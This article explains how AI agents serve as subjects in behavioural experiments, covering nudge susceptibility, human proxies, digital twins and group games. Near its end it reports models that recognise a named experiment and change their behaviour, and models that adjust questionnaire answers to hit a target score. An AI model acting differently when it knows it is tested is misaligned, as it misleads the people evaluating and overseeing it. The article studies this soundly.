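# AI agents as participants in behavioural experiments, and what the results mean for deployment in high-stakes settings

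## What an experiment with AI participants is

An experiment with AI participants is a behavioural experiment, like those psychologists and economists run on people, in which an AI system takes the place of the human subject. The researcher describes a situation, asks for a judgement or a choice, records the reply, and then changes one feature of the situation to see whether the reply changes. The method dates from about 2022. Its early users mostly wanted a cheap way to predict what people would do. Many researchers now want to know how the AI systems behave, because these systems have begun to shop, negotiate and give advice on people's behalf. People cite the results in arguments about whether AI should triage patients, screen job applicants, inform judges or advise on military crises.

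### Language models, agents and runs

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) is, given the text so far. Formally, it is a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", while "bananas" is more likely after "Can you eat". To write a reply, the program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The model learns the distribution by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers then usually adjust it further, for instance by training it to favour the kinds of answers that people rate highly. A model's behaviour in an experiment therefore reflects both habits learned from human writing and habits added by the developer, and researchers cannot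 easily separate the two.

The prompt is the text a researcher or user supplies. Many systems reserve one part of it, the system prompt, for instructions that hold for the whole conversation, such as "You are an assistant to a hospital nurse". In an experiment, the prompt contains a scenario, which is the situation the participant must judge or act on. The prompt wording and the answer format matter more than a newcomer would expect. Prompt wording is how the scenario and its instructions are phrased, and answer format is the form the reply must take, such as one letter from a list or free text.

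Another setting, the temperature, controls how the program draws from its probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A then comes up about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 60% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so A comes up every time. The researcher's choice of temperature can therefore make the same model's answers look divided or unanimous. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) sets the temperature to 1 for all ten of its models to get the variety of answers that a simulated population needs.

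A run is one complete trial of a model on one prompt. The model carries nothing over from earlier runs unless the researcher puts it into the prompt. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) use this to give the same simulated respondents every version of a question, which would reveal to human subjects what the experiment is testing.

An AI agent is a language model set up to make decisions or take actions, with instructions, a memory and any tools it can use. A shopping agent, for example, receives a web page, plans a step and clicks, then repeats this with each new page until it has confirmed an order. An AI participant is an AI agent that takes the place of a human subject. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI participants reproduce human studies, defines an agent as a model together with its specification, because the same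 model can behave quite differently under different specifications. Any finding about a model is therefore about how it behaves under particular instructions.

### A small experiment, worked through

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent that picks phone contracts for customers favours whichever one the seller marks as the default. The prompt describes two similar contracts and asks the agent to choose one. In the treatment condition, one contract is labelled "default option". The control condition uses the same text without the label. The researcher runs each condition 100 times, and the agent chooses that contract in 70 of the treatment runs and 40 of the control runs. The treatment effect is the difference in behaviour between two conditions that differ only in the thing being tested, here 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points. Without the control runs, the researcher might credit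 the label with all 70 choices.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 6.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

Random assignment means letting chance decide which participant gets which condition. In a human experiment, this spreads cautious and careless people evenly across both groups. Fresh runs of one model do not differ in that way, but the experimenter should still randomise which contract is listed first and which one is marked, so that a tendency to favour the first item on a list does not bias the result. The order of the runs should also be random, because a company may update its model during the experiment.

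The experiment establishes that adding two words shifted the choice by something like 30 points for this agent and this text, but not why. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Psychology* that a good control has to rule out other explanations of the same behaviour. One obvious alternative here is that any label at all attracts the choice. A third condition, with a meaningless tag such as "option in blue", would help to separate the effect of the label's meaning from the effect of having a label.

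More runs would not show whether the effect holds for other wordings. With 10,000 runs per condition, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.3 points either side, but every run still uses a single phrasing. More runs would also not show whether the effect holds for other models, and effects can differ in size even between two models from the same company. Horton and colleagues asked agents to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and presented one division as the status quo. They estimate that this label multiplied the odds of a division being chosen by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and about 1.4 for GPT-4o. It is also unknown whether the effect holds in real use, where customers state their needs, contracts differ in price, and somebody may check the order before it goes through.

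A treatment effect also doesn't show whether the change in behaviour is harmful. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game in which players pay to uncover information about baskets of prizes and then pick one. The models were more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice appears that leave every option open. But the default in this game was usually a good basket. GPT-4o Mini earned about 143 points without a default and about 180 with one, while people went from about 161 to 175. If the default had been a bad basket, accepting it as readily would have lowered the models' scores.

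Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, ran an experiment similar to the invented one, but much larger. They sent 3,600 agents, built on six recent models, into a simulated online grocery to choose between two products in each of six categories. Each product was the target for half of the agents, so the expected rate of choosing the target without a nudge was 50%, which matched the control agents' rate. When the page opened with the target already selected, agents kept it about 92% of the time with step-by-step reasoning off and about 86% with reasoning set high, effects of about 42 and 36 percentage points. When a label named the target as the product with the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time with reasoning off and 98% with reasoning set high, so more reasoning increased the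 effect. This result is harder to interpret, since a shopper with nothing else to go on might sensibly follow the label.

### Two purposes

The same 200 runs with the phone contracts can support two different claims. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) makes this point about such experiments in general. If the researcher treats the agent as a human proxy, an AI participant that serves to predict what people would do, the claim is that a default label would sway human customers. Testing that claim requires comparing the agent's choices with data from humans, and how often agents pass that comparison is disputed. If the researcher is interested in the agent for its own sake, the claim is that this agent would favour the options sellers mark as the default if it shopped for customers. Human data cannot confirm or refute this second claim. Testing it requires the deployed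 system, which is the model as people use it in practice, with its instructions, tools, documents, users and human reviewers.

Whether a result is good depends on which claim is at issue. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) asked simulated members of the public to estimate obscure quantities. With some models, most of the simulated people gave the exact melting point of aluminium, 660 °C. This "hyper-accuracy distortion", as the paper calls it, is very unrealistic as a representation of the public, but the same accuracy would be useful in a reference tool. Conversely, an agent that shares people's tendency to accept default options is a better proxy for them but a worse purchasing agent.

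Ong describes a third use, in which the model serves as a theory of the human mind. If a program that has learned only from text makes a typically human mistake, then learning from text is enough to produce that mistake. Most of the literature, however, falls under the first two uses. Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behavioral Science*, treat both as parts of one field, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise describes AI and behavioural science as informing each other.

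### How the field began

The founding studies appeared between June 2022 and early 2023, and most of them used versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI has since retired. Their results are weak evidence about current systems, but researchers still use their designs.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated the model as a subject in its own right. GPT-3 answered six of 12 classic written problems correctly, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make. Small changes to the problems altered these results. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when the researchers listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it wrongly chose A and K. Binz and Schulz suspected that the famous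 version of the problem was in GPT-3's training text. This kind of recognition, in which a model identifies a scenario as a known experiment or a test, has been a problem for the field ever since.

Aher and colleagues simulated pools of subjects by varying the surname and title in the prompt, then reran four well-known experiments. The largest model matched the human findings in three of them: a game of bargaining over money, a test of how people judge confusing sentences, and Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter tells participants to give electric shocks. The fourth produced the aluminium result. Argyle and colleagues simulated American voters. For each respondent in several large surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory (party, race, sex, age, income) and had GPT-3 continue it, which gave them a "silicon sample" to compare with the human one. In one study,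 human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human word lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) counts more than 1,300 citations of Argyle and colleagues' paper since its journal publication in 2023.

Horton's paper, first circulated in 2023, compared language models to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person with stated preferences and perfect rationality that economists reason about. A language model can play a similar role, with its preferences stated in the prompt. The 2026 version reruns the experiments on newer models because the original GPT-3 results are, in its words, "woefully out-of-date". The programme of "machine psychology", which Hagendorff and colleagues began to set out in 2023, instead studies the models' own behaviour.

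That second line of research has since become more important in practice. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) contrasts agents with older systems such as spam filters and credit-risk models, which return one output for a human to act on. An agent takes a series of actions, and each outcome shapes the next action. Two agents can also reach the same outcome by different routes. For example, one shopping agent may work out what the customer wants while another recommends whatever has the best ratings. An experiment that changes the ratings would distinguish them, but a count of completed purchases would not.

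### Kinds of study and what hangs on them

The studies fall into three broad kinds. Studies of individual judgement and choice give one agent a problem, such as a gamble, a moral dilemma or a set of products to choose from. Studies of group behaviour have several agents bargain, cooperate, compete or persuade one another, and may measure a property of the group more than of any one member. In the third kind, the agent plays a professional and makes the decisions that the job involves. For instance, Horton and colleagues had agents act as an employer choosing a dishwasher from applicants who differed in experience and in the wage they asked for. Once a minimum wage applied, the agents on average shifted towards more experienced applicants, as real employers had in an earlier field experiment.

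Hiring and emergency triage are high-stakes domains, settings where a wrong decision can deprive someone of life, health, liberty, livelihood or security. An agent's pull towards default options would be a nuisance in a phone shop, but if "non-urgent" is preselected when the agent sorts patients, the same pull could delay treatment for someone having a heart attack. Nobody can infer the size of the pull in triage from the phone-shop result, which is why it matters how far a result generalises.

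A finding is fragile if it disappears, shrinks or reverses under changes that should not matter to the claim. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, in 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is typical of people, some showed none, and in some the estimates moved away from the number. A researcher who ran only one version could have reported any of these results in good faith. To address this, Vaccaro proposes preregistration, a public and dated record of the hypotheses, design and analysis made before the data come in.

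Some findings are more robust to changes in the question. Horton and colleagues asked agents with different political views whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Agents with left-wing instructions judged the increase less fair than agents with right-wing instructions did, and this difference persisted across ten translations, ten changes of product or setting, and ten versions written to eliminate it. The only exception to the left-right pattern was in the translated versions, where "liberal" agents rated the increase slightly fairer than "moderate" agents did.

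A fragile finding can mislead people making decisions about deployment in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by indicating a danger that the deployed system does not have, which may keep a useful tool out of a hospital. It can also give false reassurance by missing a real danger. For example, a triage agent might ignore the default option in the one wording its testers tried but follow it in the wording used on the ward.

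## Deciding whether the agents stand for people or for themselves

Before writing a prompt, a researcher must decide whose behaviour the results will describe. Suppose a health ministry and a hospital both experiment with the same language model. The ministry wants to know whether a letter would persuade the public to take minor complaints to a pharmacist instead of an emergency department, so its agents are human proxies. The hospital plans to have an agent answer its telephone line and wants to know which callers that agent would send to the emergency department.

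### What each choice demands

A human proxy must match human data on the quantity the researcher wants to predict. If the ministry wants to predict the effect of a letter, the agents must respond to the letter as people do, and not only share the public's average opinion of pharmacists. The human data should also come from the population of interest. Several of the largest comparisons so far used only people in the United States, and a good match there is weak evidence that the agents would match people in rural India.

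A study of the agent itself doesn't need to show that the agent behaves like a person, but the test conditions must resemble the agent's real use. The hospital's results would be misleading if the testers used a different version of the model, left out the hospital's instructions and documents, or replaced rambling callers with tidy one-paragraph cases. Nurses' decisions are still useful as a standard for judging the quality of the agent's decisions.

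The two purposes also call for different prompts. A proxy usually gets a persona, a description of the person it should imitate, while the hospital's agent should get only its working instructions. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested prompts that explained the experimental design and guided the model's reasoning. They used four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to simulate two games in which players must work out what others know or will do. The models came close to human choices only when the prompt included both additions. For a simpler task, estimating demand for a product, explaining the design was enough. Both additions are legitimate for a proxy, provided that the closer match holds up on new human data. In a study of the agent's own behaviour, they would coach the agent and tell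 it that it was in an experiment, which callers to a hospital would not do.

### Four ways to match people

"The agents behave like people" can mean at least four things. For example, a city considering a letter that asks households to save water might measure willingness to save on a scale from 0 to 10, among people and in two simulations.

| | People | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
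| Without the letter | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| With the letter | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Average of both groups | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Effect of the letter | +2 | 0 | +2 |

Simulation A matches the human average exactly but misses the letter's effect. A city that checked only the average would trust this simulation and drop a letter that works. Simulation B overstates everyone's willingness by three points in both conditions, so the error cancels when one condition is subtracted from the other, and the treatment effect is correct.

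The spread of answers is a third quantity. Suppose half the people who get the letter answer 2 and half answer 10. Their average is 6, and a simulation in which every agent answers 6 would reproduce both the average and the effect, but the city would not learn that half its households are barely willing to save. The fourth quantity is change over time. If people's average answer falls back to 4 within six months and the agents' average stays at 6, a simulation that was accurate in the first week gives the wrong forecast for the year.

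Researchers also need a rule for deciding whether agents match people. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, uses equivalence tests. The researcher sets a margin in advance, and the agents match only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference from people lies within it. This is better than treating any non-significant difference as a match, because a small or noisy sample can hide a large difference. In one game, people contribute about 0.50 of their points in the first round, and the margin is 0.10 either way. Llama 3.1 contributed 0.55 on average over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.08, so the model passes, although the difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

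To compare the spread of answers, Bin Tareaf measures how far the agents' answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. The test is a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 points. Each player receives the points requested, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one less than the other player. People most often request 17. The answers would have to move by about 0.6 of a point for the closest model, Qwen3-32B, and by about 5.7 points for the most distant, Qwen3-4B.

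### The first large tests, with GPT-4

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict treatment effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated a representative sample's responses to each experiment's materials, and the researchers compared the simulated responses across conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as good as people's forecasts.

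A correlation measures how consistently larger predictions go with larger effects, not whether the predictions are the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4 made roughly this kind of error. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with a slightly revised archive of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They reported that the predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. In an article on the study, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts the exaggeration at about a factor of two.

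An error of that size matters even when researchers use the forecast only to plan a trial. Suppose a model forecasts that a message will raise vaccination from 50% to 54%. A trial with the customary 80% chance of detecting that rise needs about 2,450 people in each group. If the real rise is 2 points, a trial of this size has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 9,800 people per group.

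GPT-4 might have scored well because its training data included the results. The *Nature* paper provides some evidence against this, since the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before the training cutoff. In the paper's second archive, which contains 15 megastudies (experiments that test many treatments at once on a large sample), correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

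Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested how often a model reproduces the findings of published studies. The 2025 revision of the paper covers 156 experiments from psychology and management, each repeated with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. They did worse on studies that involved race, gender or ethics. Overall, their effects were two to three times as large as the human ones on a standard scale.

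The most troubling result is that the models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the experiments in which people had shown none. If half of 200 proposed treatments change what people do, then at the middle of the reported ranges the models would find an effect for about 77 of the 100 treatments that work and about 75 of the 100 that don't. A significant result in the simulation would then provide almost no information about whether people respond at all. Cui and colleagues point out that the simulated data contain less noise, so some of the unexpected effects could be small real ones that the human studies missed. The calculation is therefore pessimistic, but a researcher with only the simulation cannot tell these from false positives.

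Published human results are also an uncertain benchmark. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers retested findings from 164 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the findings held up, often with weaker effects. The models' results in Cui and colleagues' study matched the published literature more often than the new human data did in this project. The comparison is loose because the two sets of studies differ, but it is consistent with the suspicion that models partly reproduce what researchers have written about people.

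### Newer models and digital twins

Newer models can come closer to the size of effects seen in people, but results vary greatly between models. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label from an AI system. They had three models answer in place of each participant and ran the same statistical analysis on all the data. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma 2's and 16.8% in those of Llama 3.2, a very small model. All four data sets would support the claim that the label has an effect, but a platform that used the Llama result to decide whether to adopt labels would greatly overestimate their effect on its users.

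Other researchers try to imitate particular individuals. A digital twin is a human proxy built from information about one real person, such as earlier survey answers. The most encouraging result comes from Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), which summarises a project with 1,052 Americans. Each person gave a two-hour interview, and the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt of that person's agent. On a large social survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent with that relative accuracy matches 68% of the person's original answers.

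Raw accuracy can overstate how well a twin represents its original. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a program that answers yes for everybody is right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern across 17 tasks. Their twins were 68% to 72% accurate, depending on the model, but the correlations between twins and their originals on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, likewise reported in September on a new study in which twins failed to replicate the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

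Zhang and Ma also tested whether the twins reproduced 16 experimental effects that the human originals had shown. Twins built on Gemma 4 reproduced five, compared with six for two other models, seven for two versions of DeepSeek V3, and 11 for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Gemma 4 is also a recent model, so recency doesn't explain the ranking.

Many of the failures came from answers that were too sensible. In the anchoring task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an irrelevant number. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in 93% to nearly 100% of cases, so the irrelevant number could have little effect on their estimates. Aher and colleagues found the same hyper-accuracy with the melting point of aluminium. Another task offers a vaccine to test whether people prefer doing nothing to acting. About 45% of people typically refuse it, but the twins' refusal rates ranged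 from 0.2% to 9.4% in the five models for which the paper gives figures.

The twins were also nearly insensitive to time. Zhang and Ma used survey data from the COVID-19 pandemic and changed the date and the news in the prompt. For three of four models, accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point, even though the models usually identified the given date. Public opinion in a crisis can change within weeks, and a proxy with this defect could miss the change.

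### Groups of agents and groups of people

Simulated groups also most clearly fail to match human groups in how their behaviour changes over time. Bin Tareaf ran 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, through five group games for which human results are well documented, in 9,115 runs. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player, so the group receives 1.6 points in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People typically start by contributing about half their points and fall to about 15% by the tenth round, as they tire of subsidising players who give little.

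Eight of the 11 models with complete data matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven ended up contributing more than at the start, three never changed, and the only one that declined had started far below the human level. Testing only the first round would have made most of these models look like good proxies for people. A much simpler program with a fixed rule of contributing when others do matched the human decline better than ten of the 11 language models, with its contributions falling from 48% to 7% of its points.

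The researcher then let players punish each other by paying one point to take three from another player. In human experiments, this option raises contributions. Among the agents, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percentage points. Most models used punishment in nearly every run, and contributions fell furthest where the agents spent the most on it. A regulator who used these agents to predict whether fines would make people cooperate could wrongly conclude that fines would reduce cooperation.

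If the agents stand for themselves, the same result would give a company reason to test whether cooperation collapses when it lets purchasing agents penalise one another. But all 12 models ran on a single consumer graphics card, and several are years old, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Some of the matches and mismatches also depended on presentation. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation in another game by 58 percentage points. Such changes of form had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changes of content, such as a selfish persona, did in 56 of 111. Even so, a change in the prompt's format can make a validated proxy unreliable.

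Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had more success with short discussions of foreign policy. Their human benchmark includes 760 individuals, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which advisers counsel a leader. The researchers replaced each group member with a GPT-4o agent, gave it a persona from the original survey and let the agents discuss the problem in a chat. There were three problems:

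- choosing a response to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost;
- judging whether a damaging military incident was deliberate;
- judging a proposal that came from either one's own side or an adversary.

For individuals, the simulation matched the human results on all three, with an effect in the first two and none in the third. For groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons, and four of six also agreed on whether the effect was statistically significant. Six comparisons are few, and the human study dates from 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included it. The human participants were survey respondents, so even a perfect match would not validate war games in which agents play national leaders.

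The simulation agreed with the human data on the average effect, but not on who was affected. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 ways in which a personal characteristic might change a treatment's effect. The simulation and the human data agreed in 91 of them (84%), but only because neither showed a significant pattern. Six of the others were significant only in people and 11 only in the agents, so no significant pattern appeared in both. Members of the simulated groups also disagreed with one another less than people did on two of the three problems.

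### The case for proxies

Supporters of using agents as human proxies can accept nearly all of this and still want to use them. A researcher with twenty draft messages and money to test only three could use agents to choose among them, and the usual alternative is to ask colleagues. GPT-4 forecast effects about as well as pooled human forecasters, and Bickley notes that combining the two did better than either alone.

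A wrong scale does no harm here, because doubling every forecast doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the true effects of ten messages have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best message will on average be about 1.5 points better than a typical one. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the message with the highest forecast gains about 1.3 points if forecasts have a correlation of 0.85 with true effects, and about 0.6 points if the correlation is 0.4. The lower correlation may be more realistic, because the 0.85 comes from pooling 70 studies on different subjects, and telling ten versions of one message apart is harder.

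Zhu and colleagues compare simulated participants to a convenience sample, such as the paid volunteers on whom much of social science relies. Those volunteers don't represent the population either, yet experiments on them often find treatment effects similar to those in representative samples. Researchers can also use simulations to try out designs that would be slow or expensive to run with people, and to find confusing questions before any human sees them. Ashokkumar and colleagues suggest using them to pick out published effects that need replication. They also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, since a model that can rank helpful messages can also rank harmful ones.

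### The case against, and the replies

Critics mainly object that the agents don't reach their answers the way people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in new situations too far from their training data. This is a serious problem for policy, because a government most needs a forecast when it is about to do something new. The high correlations for unpublished studies partly answer the objection, because they show that GPT-4 was doing more than recalling results. But a new survey about a familiar subject may still be close to the model's training data.

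Bin Tareaf tested the objection by changing the rules of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, a player who rejects receives 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earns more. Only one model used 40 as its cutoff, and it was the only one in the set trained specifically for reasoning. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to people's in the original game. A third model accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. A match with people in the original game would not have shown how a model would respond to the new rules.

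A model that gets the mechanism of human behaviour wrong can still be used to forecast that behaviour if it has a good record under similar conditions. But anyone who doesn't know why the model works as a proxy for people needs new human data to tell where it will stop working.

The second objection is that simulated people are both too uniform and too stereotyped. Agents with the same persona may give nearly identical answers, while the differences between personas are exaggerated. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, the interaction between the credibility label and political affiliation accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in people's answers and 0.8% in Gemma 2's, so the label's effect depended more on politics in the simulation than it did among people. The 11 patterns that appeared only among the simulated foreign-policy participants also suggest exaggerated differences. Errors are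 also uneven across groups. According to Bickley, the *Nature* study found that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

Personas cause a related problem in experimental design. Zhang and Ma explain that telling a model its character is 65 years old may also make it answer as though the character were retired, in poor health and on a lower income, because these traits often appear together in text. A researcher who changes only the age in the prompt has then changed several things at once, and cannot attribute the difference in answers to age. One remedy is to tell the model what the experiment varies and what stays fixed, as Kong and colleagues do.

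Another remedy is to train models on human behaviour. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's match with the distribution of human answers improved by 36% in studies left out of its training, which addresses the complaint about uniformity. Predicting individuals is harder. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, followed 591 people, each through several of 12 decision tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. It consistently beat Centaur, an earlier model trained on psychology experiments, but only slightly. When it predicted social decisions from a different kind of task, the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice rose from roughly 30% to 31%.

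Training of this kind also requires human data, which are scarcest in the complicated situations where simulation would be most useful. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) concludes that models can complement human participants but cannot replace them.

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop that idea statistically. They keep a human sample and use the model's predictions to make the estimate more precise. The basic formula, as Zhu and colleagues apply it, is

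corrected effect = simulated effect for everyone + (human effect in a sample − simulated effect in the same sample).

Suppose 10,000 simulated residents show an effect of 8 points. A survey of 500 real residents shows 3 points, and the agents modelled on those 500 show 7. The corrected estimate is 8 + (3 − 7) = 4 points. The human sample corrects for the model's systematic exaggeration, and the large simulation can reduce the noise, but only if the agents' errors are fairly consistent.

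In the foreign-policy experiments, the simulation was not consistent enough to help much. With a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.086 using people alone, 0.100 with the full correction and 0.085 with a version that gave the simulation little weight. Zhu and colleagues also tried human samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people, where outside information should be most valuable. Adding the simulation reduced the error in 41% of 120,000 trials and increased it on average. GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one might help more, but these results show that a simulation can get the direction of an effect right and still add almost nothing to a modest human survey.

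### Forecasting how the public will respond to a policy

Most of the successes so far concern answers to survey questions, but a policy usually aims to change what people do, often over months or years. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) therefore built an automated system to predict the outcomes of field experiments, which measure behaviour in real settings, and applied it to 276 of them. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes what appears to be a larger version of the same project, with 319 field experiments, in which GPT-4 chose the correct outcome about 78% of the time. It did worse on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries, where human evidence tends to be thinnest. Such forecasts are useful for deciding what to try first, but roughly one in five was wrong.

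When agents stand in for people, their results can help researchers decide which policies to test on people. The results can also support a cautious prediction about the direction of an effect if the same model, with the same prompt, has already predicted similar human experiments well. They cannot by themselves establish the size of the effect. Halving every forecast would not solve this, because models exaggerate effects by different amounts and some understate them. Predicting which groups will respond, or whether the response will last, requires separate human evidence.

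In the vaccine scenario, a government that planned its campaign around twins who hardly ever refuse would order doses for nearly everyone and spend little on persuasion, then find that many people refused. The ministry with the letter about pharmacists could defensibly have agents rank twenty drafts, test the best three in a trial with real patients, and use only the trial's figures to decide how many staff the emergency departments need.

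## Testing an agent's judgements and choices

The hospital that wants to know how its own telephone agent will behave does not need the agent to resemble people. But most established tests of judgement come from experimental psychology, and the agent's underlying model was trained on textbooks that describe those tests and their results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that 21 models could reproduce questions from four widely used English psychological questionnaires, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

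### Three explanations for a human-like answer

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several people secretly working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. Participants go along with the group about 37% of the time. An AI agent might do the same for at least three reasons. It may have a general tendency to give way to majorities, which it would also show at work. It may have recognised the experiment and behaved as subjects are expected to. Or it may be recalling an answer from published accounts of this task. Only the first would lead the agent to accept a wrong reading of a patient's chart because three colleagues in a shared chat had made the same mistake.

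An experimenter can separate these explanations by independently varying whether the prompt names the experiment and whether it uses the textbook material or invented material with the same structure.

| Version of the test | Standing tendency predicts | Recognition predicts | Recall predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named, textbook material | Effect | Effect only if the model identifies the test unaided | Effect |
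| Not named, invented material | Effect | Little or no effect | No effect |
| Named, textbook material | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| Named, invented material | Effect | Effect | Little or no effect |

The rows with invented material are the most informative, because a model may recognise a famous task even if the prompt doesn't name it. Real results can be a mixture of the three.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran five classic experiments in all four versions. The named prompts told the model, for example, that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch experiment, while the others presented the same task as routine work. The invented material replaced Asch's lines with strings of symbols, and well-known quantities with imaginary commodities. Bose also varied the persona. Some prompts had none, some described the participant as warm, cooperative and fond of group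 harmony, and some described it as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing.

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations per experiment, each run with 20 random seeds on 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 runs, including those from two further experiments that did not work as intended. Each result below rests on 120 to 160 usable runs per combination, and those runs reuse the same few items, so the total matters less than it might seem.

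### Conformity

Without the experiment's name, no model conformed in more than 1% of runs. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models from Meta, but it raised the conformity rate of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 0% to 83.3% on the textbook lines when the model had no persona. A researcher who had tested only the named version on this model would have reported that it conforms more than twice as often as people do, and an employer might have kept it out of team chats because of a false alarm.

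In the runs where it conformed, the model often stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. That explanation is itself generated text and does not reveal why the model conformed, but it is evidence that the model had not simply misjudged the lines.

The name may also have worked as an instruction, since a participant can infer from "conformity" what to do even if it has never heard of Asch. An experimenter could check this by giving the line task a false label, such as "anchoring study", and seeing which behaviour follows, but Bose has not yet done so.

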